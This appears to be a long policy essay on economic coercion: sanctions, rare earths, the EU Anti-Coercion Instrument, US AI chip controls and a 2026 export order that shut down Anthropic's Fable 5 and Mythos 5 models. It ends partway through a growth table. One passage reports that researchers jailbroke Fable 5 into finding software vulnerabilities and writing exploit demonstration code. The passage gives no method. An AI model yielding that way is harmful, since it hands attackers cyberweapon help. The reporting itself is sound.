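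Reserves have shifted more, but slowly. According to the International Monetary Fund, the dollar's share of central banks' reserves fell from about 71 percent in 2000 to 59 percent at the end of 2021. It is now 57 percent, so most of the decline came before the freeze. The euro's share is about 20 percent. In a 2022 study, Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found that only about a quarter of the shift away from the dollar over two decades had gone to the renminbi. Most of the rest went to smaller currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars, which a central bank worried about Western sanctions would be unlikely to choose.

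Gold purchases are better evidence of fear, because no foreign government can freeze bars in a country's own vaults. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to the World Gold Council, about twice the annual average of the previous decade.

China has prepared for a cut-off without trying to replace the dollar. It launched its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, in 2015, after seeing the United States sanction Russia over Crimea. CIPS now has about 1,700 participants in more than 120 countries, far fewer than SWIFT. Fishman thinks Beijing wants a system that it could expand quickly in a crisis. If so, the current size of CIPS is a poor guide to how well it would protect China. Xi Jinping has also called for the renminbi to become a reserve currency, in a speech that the Communist Party's main journal published in early 2026.

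The United States has therefore suffered little harm from its sanctions so far, though the harm could increase suddenly if these preparations work. The threat that users will leave also seems weakest where they have no good alternative, which is where coercion does the most harm.

Building an alternative can take more than a decade, as Europe's satellite navigation system did. The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. European governments did not want to rely on a system that a foreign military could degrade or switch off, and they also hoped for industrial benefits. In 2002 they approved their own system, Galileo, over American objections. It began offering services in December 2016 and has cost more than €10 billion.

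Galileo gave Europeans a fallback for GPS without setting off a doom loop. Phones can use both systems at once, and they find their position more reliably when they do, so Europeans did not have to give up GPS. Banks can similarly belong to both SWIFT and CIPS. This kind of protection is less wasteful than in the model because no one has to choose between systems. But the prospect of a new system will not deter a US president if it takes fourteen years to build, because presidents can serve for only eight.

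### Retaliation

Retaliation works faster. In 2018 the US Commerce Department cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its American suppliers, including chipmakers. Within weeks, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It survived because President Trump granted Xi's request for a reprieve. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting rare earth exports, and the United States agreed to negotiate.

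China gives up little by withholding rare earths, since by Fishman's figures it earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting them and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that a 30 percent disruption to the American supply of just one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US economic output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. The shortages of 2025 did far less damage, but even a hundredth of that estimate would exceed what China earns from these exports.

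Mutual dependence is most likely to produce a truce when each side can hurt the other quickly, both know it, and both expect the trade to remain worth having. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence makes a state cautious if it expects trade to continue, but more willing to fight if it expects to be cut off soon, as Japan was in 1941.

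Governments often learn how strong the other side is only when it hurts them. American officials probably misjudged Iran's ability to close the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Iran hit a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, and tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil stopped sailing while those carrying Iranian oil continued. In March the United States, although at war with Iran, lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil to lower prices. It also eased sanctions on Russian oil without getting any concession on Ukraine in return.

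Escalation becomes more likely when a state expects its leverage to fade. Targets begin adapting as soon as pressure starts, so Fishman advises against tightening sanctions gradually. That may be good advice for one government, but if both sides follow it, each will open with its strongest measures. China also has some reason to use its hold over rare earths before new refineries elsewhere weaken that hold.

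Experts disagree about whether China or the United States would win. The economist Adam Posen argued in April 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning that it can answer any American measure with a stronger one. Fishman replies that the dollar, advanced chips and jet engines are harder to replace than refined rare earths, and that the United States lacks the willingness to endure economic pain. A truce is less stable if advisers on each side think their government would win another round.

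In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman compare the spread of economic weapons to that of nuclear weapons. The United States once had a near-monopoly on economic weapons, and it now faces rivals that can use them against it. The comparison fits the legal tools well, since China has copied American rules on foreign-made products and much of American sanctions law. But hubs such as financial centres spread far more slowly. North Korea managed to build nuclear weapons despite being one of the world's poorest countries, but it could not make Pyongyang a financial centre by decree.

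Economic weapons are also harder to destroy than nuclear weapons. Cold War planners feared a first strike that would eliminate the other side's missiles. Cutting off China's banks would leave its rare earth refineries intact, so neither side can disarm the other in one blow, which should make a truce more stable. But while a nuclear arsenal can deter for decades, an economic weapon weakens once others expect its use and start building alternatives.

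### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Countries too small to retaliate alone can try to do so together. In late 2021 China began blocking Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in Vilnius. Lithuania could not impose trade measures in reply, because EU members have handed that power to the EU. Two years later the EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate on a member's behalf.

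The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as a foreign country applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must also interfere in their "legitimate sovereign choices". Stating a position counts as an act, so the definition would cover punishment meant to make a government retract a remark about Taiwan. It does not cover measures meant only to deny the target something, because the foreign country must be trying to influence a particular act.

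The EU must also consider how severe the pressure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, and whether the foreign country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern. The preamble's examples of such concerns are human rights and peace, which are also the reasons the EU gives for its own sanctions. The preamble also treats the 1970 declaration's ban on economic coercion as binding customary law. European governments have generally refused to support the General Assembly's resolutions against coercive measures, but this ban is useful to them because it lets the EU answer illegal coercion with countermeasures.

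The procedure has several steps:

| Step | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | 4 months |
| Determine that it is coercion | Council of member governments, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Seek a settlement and assess whether to respond | Commission | 6 months |
| Bring countermeasures into effect | Commission, after consulting a committee of member states | 3 months after adoption |

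If each step took the maximum time normally allowed, the EU would take about fifteen months to retaliate. The Commission can move faster, and in justified cases it can act without first warning the other country. It can impose tariffs and many other restrictions, including limits on services and investment, but its response may not exceed the injury to the EU.

No single government can veto a finding of coercion, because it requires a qualified majority of 15 of the 27 EU members, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* points out that EU sanctions, by contrast, need every member's approval.

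In January 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them EU members, with tariffs of 10 percent, rising to 25, unless Denmark sold Greenland to the United States. The threat fitted the definition almost perfectly. French president Emmanuel Macron urged the EU to activate the instrument, but it had not done so when Trump backed down at Davos a few days later. The Perspective (2026), a student magazine, compared the episode to China's treatment of Lithuania and called on the EU to use its new power.

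The instrument may have helped without being activated. The legal scholar Anna Horn, in *Antitvångsinstrumentet*, considers it most useful as a deterrent, since the costs of activating it are hard to predict and would fall on some members more than others. Simulations in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, a study by the German research institute cep, suggest that European countermeasures could deter even China if they hit its economic weak points. But Fishman thinks American public opposition constrained Trump over Greenland, and share prices had also fallen. Since all these pressures worked in the same direction, nobody can say how much the instrument contributed.

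The EU had not used it by November 2026, when Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argued in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the obstacle was a lack of political will. In *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a Global Trade Policy Observatory paper, Schaupp examines 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. No episode directly affected more than seven members, and twelve members do not appear in the data. A finding of coercion would therefore always have needed votes from governments that had little at stake and would be risking retaliation for other members' sake.

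That doesn't mean they would have refused. But *The EU's geoeconomic gap* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also blames the EU's failure to use its existing tools on its members' differing interests and its complicated procedures. Schaupp proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control over the response. This would make it harder for governments to avoid calling a powerful country's actions coercion for fear of offending it.

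China has meanwhile made it riskier for Europe to act. France and Germany jointly asked in October for a way to respond rapidly when others weaponize trade, according to Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). The following month, Beijing threatened to retaliate over a new European measure, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). The EU is also considering whether to make companies in key sectors buy critical parts from at least three suppliers. An opinion article published by PubAffairs Bruxelles warns that new Chinese rules could let Beijing punish those companies for complying.

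Europe does have some leverage over China, however. On 9 October 2026 the two sides agreed to cap Europe's imports of Chinese hybrid cars, and China promised to license rare earths more predictably. Zurstrassen and Schaupp see the deal as a sign of what talks can achieve when backed by credible leverage.

### Courts, companies and officials

The US Supreme Court ended Trump's widest use of tariffs as a threat. In 2025 he imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Small importers, including a toy company and a wine merchant, sued. In February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs.

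The judgment took away a tool that had let the president announce a tariff one day and withdraw it the next. But Trump immediately turned to another law that allows a temporary tariff of up to 15 percent. In June his administration opened an investigation into German drug prices under Section 301, which permits retaliation against foreign practices that Washington considers unfair. These laws impose time limits or require investigations, so they slow a president down but do not stop him.

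The ruling barred the president from using the 1977 law to impose tariffs but left intact its sanctions powers, which include freezing foreigners' assets. In the year to spring 2026, Trump sanctioned a Brazilian supreme court judge, the president of Colombia and several judges of the International Criminal Court. In March he threatened to "cut off all trade" with Spain after it refused to let American forces use its bases during the war with Iran. Fishman thinks most such actions are legally sound.

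Companies can restrain a government when its measures hurt them too. In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Rusal, a Russian company and one of the world's largest aluminium producers. Aluminium prices rose by about 30 percent in two weeks, and European manufacturers and governments protested. The Treasury soon gave customers more time, and in January 2019 it lifted the sanctions after Rusal's main owner reduced his stake.

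Canada sends more than three quarters of its exports to the United States, but it had similar protection because tariffs on those goods would also hurt Americans. One economist estimated that a 25 percent tariff would cost the average American household about $700. It would also disrupt car factories and fuel supplies. Trump exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff actually charged on Canadian goods was 3.1 percent. This protection depends on having powerful customers in the coercing country, which Iranian patients and Cuban shopkeepers lack.

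Officials' stated reluctance to use sanctions has been the weakest restraint. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew warned against the "overuse of sanctions" in 2016, and Trump said in 2024 that he wanted to use them "as little as possible". Yet according to Fishman, every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor.

The Biden administration came closest to reforming the sanctions system. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Treasury staff had written a draft of about 40 pages in 2021 proposing a substantial overhaul. The review that the department published in October 2021 was eight pages long, and people familiar with the draft told the newspaper that only its weakest recommendations had survived. The review advised officials to link sanctions to clear objectives, work with allies and limit harm to civilians, but it did not oblige them to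 refuse a sanction.

This record also weakens the argument that a dominant state will restrain itself to keep its customers. Clayton and colleagues treat that state as a single decision-maker that considers how others will respond. But a president who imposes a sanction immediately gets credit for acting, while the loss of American influence may come years later, under a successor.

### Restraint and the balance of power

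A norm would protect countries that cannot leave an economic network, retaliate or find allies. The United States never used nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, even though North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. No similar norm protected Cuba from the American fuel embargo that deepened its energy crisis in 2026, and because Cuba controls no hub, Washington had little to fear from it. China likewise continued to restrict exports to Japan after agreeing to a truce with the United States.

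Between the ZTE case and the 2025 truce, the United States became more careful, largely because China had prepared to use its existing hold over rare earths. Neither government had come to think it wrong to cripple a foreign company. If new mines and refineries end China's hold, the United States will lose much of its reason to be careful. A norm could outlast such a change, as the nuclear taboo outlasted the end of the Cold War.

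Domestic law is a partial exception, because courts do not consider how strong the foreign country is. When the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, countries that could never have retaliated got the same relief as China. That relief was incidental, since the importers had sued to protect their own money and the judges were deciding how much power Congress had given the president. Congress could increase that power by passing another law.

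## How is AI advantage already used through economic channels?

A hospital in Lyon that uses an American chatbot depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, a Taiwanese chip factory and a data centre that may be in Ireland. A government with authority over any of these suppliers can interrupt the service. Since 2022 the United States has used such authority mainly to hold China back in AI. But in June 2026 one of its orders led an American company to switch off its two newest AI models for all users, including Americans.

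### The layers of supply

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run a copy. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. Most leading American developers keep theirs secret, so customers send requests to a model running in a data centre and get back only the answers.

| Layer | Who controls it | What users keep after a cut-off |
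|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML of the Netherlands, which alone sells the most advanced lithography machines, and a few American and Japanese firms | Installed machines, until they need parts or service |
| Chips | Nvidia and other American designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of their chips | Chips they have already bought |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller operators of data centres | Their data and software, if they can move them |
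| Model weights | The developer, until it publishes them | Every copy they have downloaded |
| Use of a running model | The developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Past answers |

The United States also has authority over the foreign firms, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the foreign direct product rule covers chips that TSMC makes with American tools. It has used diplomacy to stop some sales that this authority doesn't cover. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, largely because the United States asked it not to.

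Cutting off access to a running model, at the bottom of the table, takes effect within hours. A cut-off of chipmaking machines, at the top, takes years to have an effect because a factory can keep making chips with the machines it has. But no other company sells machines like ASML's best, while a customer who loses one running model may be able to switch to another within days. In Keohane and Nye's terms, users of a running model are highly sensitive to a cut-off but may not be very vulnerable to one.

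Model weights are the hardest layer to control. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, but the code spread abroad anyway, partly because a publisher printed it as a book, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. A model that stays on its developer's servers is much easier to withhold.

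Companies also withhold models on their own initiative. OpenAI began blocking requests from mainland China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chinese companies therefore already had little lawful access when the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in 2026, and most of the foreigners affected were in friendly countries.

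### Chips, from denial to sale

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department introduced licence requirements for selling China the chips best suited to training AI and the tools for making advanced chips. It also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had openly described a policy of denial, saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

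Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just outside the rule. The rule covered a chip only if it was powerful and also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept the computing power. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection speed test, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

Whether denial has worked is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed under the controls, and that the controls pushed China to develop cheaper models and give them away. They report that in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and that by 2026 they had about 61 percent of the usage among the top models.

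OpenRouter's customers can shop around, so this is better evidence of low prices than of equal ability. A narrowing gap also doesn't prove that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The controls seem to have made China's progress more expensive without stopping it, roughly as Huawei's recovery would suggest.

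In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended licensing from China to the whole world. Its "AI diffusion" framework sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Limited to roughly 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
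| Adversaries | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The US limits on chip exports were partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. But a government in the middle tier could double its limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. This was an offer compared with having no guaranteed supply, but it was closer to a threat for Poland, which had been free to buy as many chips as it could pay for. The tiers also divided the EU, with ten members in the top group and seventeen in the middle.

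The framework never took practical effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

The administration also began to trade away parts of the controls on China. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the agreement on rare earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25 percent.

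A government that believes a chip endangers national security should not care much about getting a quarter of the price. But Lutnick also gave a strategic reason for the sales, that Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack". This is close to Hirschman's influence effect, in which a state cultivates dependence before exploiting it. On this reasoning, denying a country technology makes it harder to coerce, because the United States cannot threaten to cut off what it has already cut off. The Chinese government apparently saw the danger of dependence. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that it discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200, although the chip was better than any Chinese one they could get.

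### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic, a developer based in San Francisco, released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with tasks such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of trusted partners so that they could find and repair software weaknesses before attackers exploited them.

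Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

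American citizens could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. This resembles overcompliance because an order aimed at some users cut off many others, though Anthropic could hardly have obeyed it more narrowly at such short notice.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that more than 100 American companies and institutions would get access. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

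On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate with the government about foreign partners. Those partners had reason to be impatient. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to a predecessor, Mythos Preview, to test for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

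In return for the withdrawal of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Two accounts of the danger

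David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claims that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, which left the export control as a last resort. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* instead attributed the order to concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

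Anthropic denied that the jailbreak had exposed anything unusual. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from China.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. The company also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The settlement suggests that the fault was real but modest. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

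The government probably had a wider worry about what the most advanced models could do, though some observers suspected that the June order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But a grudge would not explain why the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, which went only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On the day the controls on Fable 5 ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

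### Is using a model an export?

The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule. It had used such letters before to stop chip sales to China. This one cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

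More basically, lawyers doubted whether anything had been exported. Since 2009, BIS had held that a foreigner who uses a program on an American server receives a service, not an export, as long as no code or controlled technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the export laws, which suggests its members thought existing laws did not cover it.

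Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government could treat use of the model as an export. Export rules count "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has released. One likely government reply is that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States explicitly exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

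Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a particular answer could be controlled technology, for example if it contained instructions for a cyberattack. That might justify blocking dangerous sorts of answers. To justify blocking foreigners from using the model at all, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to catch such answers.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. The controls' doubtful legal basis had made little practical difference, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and negotiated. One letter was enough to make an AI company cut off access, whereas in 2019 Farrell and Newman thought Washington lacked the institutions to make its internet companies do so. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate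 with the government's voluntary system for reviewing new models before release.

### How the allies reacted

Some Europeans had already been warning of an American "kill switch" for AI. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, called the June order the first time Washington had effectively used it. The G7 countries met a few days later, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, described the allies as unsettled. France's AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called for more European autonomy in *Dependence Day?*

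Few of these leaders accused the United States of breaking a rule. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation". In his view, countries would be at fault only if they failed to diversify. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* also reports that many of the politicians who complained did not mention America directly. They may have been polite because they wanted access back. But they treated the shutdown as a supply failure to prepare for, which is consistent with there being no norm against it.

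Competitors saw an opportunity. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese developer promised advanced capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all of these as responses to the shutdown. The advertising surely was, but training a model takes longer than a few days, so work on the alternatives was well under way before the United States gave customers a new reason to want them.

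Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the American position to China's hold over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he expects other countries to choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker, mostly Chinese models they can run themselves. The magnet comparison is fair about speed but exaggerates the damage, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working throughout, while a car maker without magnets had to close its plant.

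### Safety regulation through an export law

The June order was not economic coercion of other countries, because the US government demanded nothing from them. Canada, for example, could not have regained access by changing a policy. But the order does show that the US government can cut the world off from an American model in an evening, and a later government could attach a demand to a similar order.

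Legally, the order was a form of denial, since it withheld a technology from users because they were foreign. For the reasons already given, it made little sense as a way of denying China anything. Its main purpose was probably safety, and the government lifted it once Anthropic had repaired the fault. But a safety rule would normally restrict a model for all users or for none, since American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. The government seems to have used an export control because it had no law that let it order a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

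If any party was under pressure to change its conduct, it was the company, which regained its market by promising to cooperate. One of those promises also gives the United States a panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 usage records for 30 days to detect misuse, and it has agreed to report malicious activity to the government. This is a sensible precaution against cyberattacks, but it also means that foreign companies and agencies may be sending their unsolved problems through a hub whose owner passes information to Washington, much as banks did with SWIFT.

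### Renting chips across borders

The 2022 chip controls left a gap because BIS did not count renting chips abroad as an export. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia, train a model there and send the weights home over the internet. Officials also suspected middlemen of diverting physical chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) names Megaspeed, in Singapore, as one of the companies under suspicion.

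A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses both problems. It requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

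The threshold for significant computing power is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 of them in 2024. Chinese customers can therefore still rent enough computing power for research or a modest business without a licence, but far too little in one place to train a leading model.

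Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a data centre in two if the sites still work as one. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides 7.9 million units, which is under the limit, but if the sites are linked, their combined 15.8 million exceeds it. Unlinked sites are counted separately. Because training needs many chips in constant contact, while a finished model can serve users from scattered locations, the rule will probably hinder Chinese companies' training more than their sales of AI services abroad.

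The same rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file regular reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

The main argument for the rule is consistency. BIS (2026) presented it as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipping chips, and it is hard to defend a ban on selling chips to a customer who may rent them instead. The rule also fits the position Fedasiuk (2026) takes in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* that the United States should sell computing power widely but keep it from China.

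One argument against denying Chinese companies rented chips is that renting gave the United States leverage. Washington could have used its influence to have chips in Malaysia switched off in a crisis, and the operators could see who was using them. Neither is possible if a Chinese company turns to Huawei's chips instead. The five countries may also conclude that American suppliers regard them as suspects. Whether denial is worthwhile depends mainly on how soon China can make enough good chips of its own. If that will take many years, denial gains useful time, but if it is close, the United States is giving up leverage for little.

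The rule is a form of denial towards China and partly a form of coercion towards the five added countries and other hosts of data centres. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, with possible penalties including import restrictions, new licence requirements and the blacklisting of companies. The United States is asking other governments to police their own data centres and threatening their trade if they do not. This closely resembles secondary sanctions and, unlike the June order, fits the ordinary definition of economic coercion.

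### China's own controls

China restricted exports of AI technology before the United States restricted exports of AI chips. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, then needed Beijing's consent to include the algorithm in any sale, and TikTok's value depends heavily on it. When American investors took control of TikTok's American operations in January 2026, ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm to them instead of selling it. China used denial to resist another country's coercion, and it worked fairly well.

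China's rules on AI models are mostly domestic regulation. A company that offers an AI service to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register the model with the country's internet regulator. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The system combines safety with political censorship, but it doesn't require anything of other countries or withhold anything from them.

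Beijing exerts a different kind of control, over imports, by discouraging H200 purchases. This resembles the policy that Clayton and colleagues derive in their model, where a government keeps its companies away from a foreign supplier so that a domestic one can grow. Chinese developers get slower or more expensive computing now, but the United States loses some of its ability to threaten them later.

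Open-weight models give China a less coercive kind of influence. Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates build on Alibaba's Qwen, but Alibaba cannot switch off downloaded copies. A country that chooses such a model gives up some quality and gains protection against being cut off by Washington or Beijing, at least for the version it has downloaded.

This protection may not last. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Free models win users whom American companies have alarmed, but a government that fears the military uses of AI will hesitate to let rivals download its best work. If the prediction is right, Rio de Janeiro could keep running its current copy of Qwen indefinitely, but it would need permission from a Chinese company, and probably from the Chinese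 government, to get a better version.

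## Would a state with a large AI lead be restrained?

When an American order shut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, customers could still use others. A country whose AI did most kinds of work better and more cheaply than anything available elsewhere could do far more harm by withholding it. The worry that nothing would restrain such a country rests on four claims:

- A large AI lead can become power over other countries through markets alone. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control of AI's bottlenecks may give states and companies power that does not come directly from military superiority.
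- No single step towards dominance crosses a recognised line. The research organisation Forethought makes this claim in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes a path to dominance "without breaking any international norms".
- Other countries therefore have no shared signal telling them when to resist. This follows from Schelling's work on limits in war, because a long series of licensing decisions and price changes contains nothing as conspicuous as a nuclear explosion.
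- Self-interest restrains the leader less as it comes to need others less. Keohane and Nye's account of asymmetric dependence implies this, and Forethought adds that a country with over half of world output could refuse any trade that threatened its lead.

The leader would be free of restraint only if all four conditions held, and the evidence against some is much stronger than against others.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

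When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country could then invest its output in more workers, who would produce more output to invest, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

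where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. Suppose country A starts with 60 units of output and country B with 40, and k is 0.001. A's growth rate is 6 percent a year at first, and B's is 4 percent.

| Years | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
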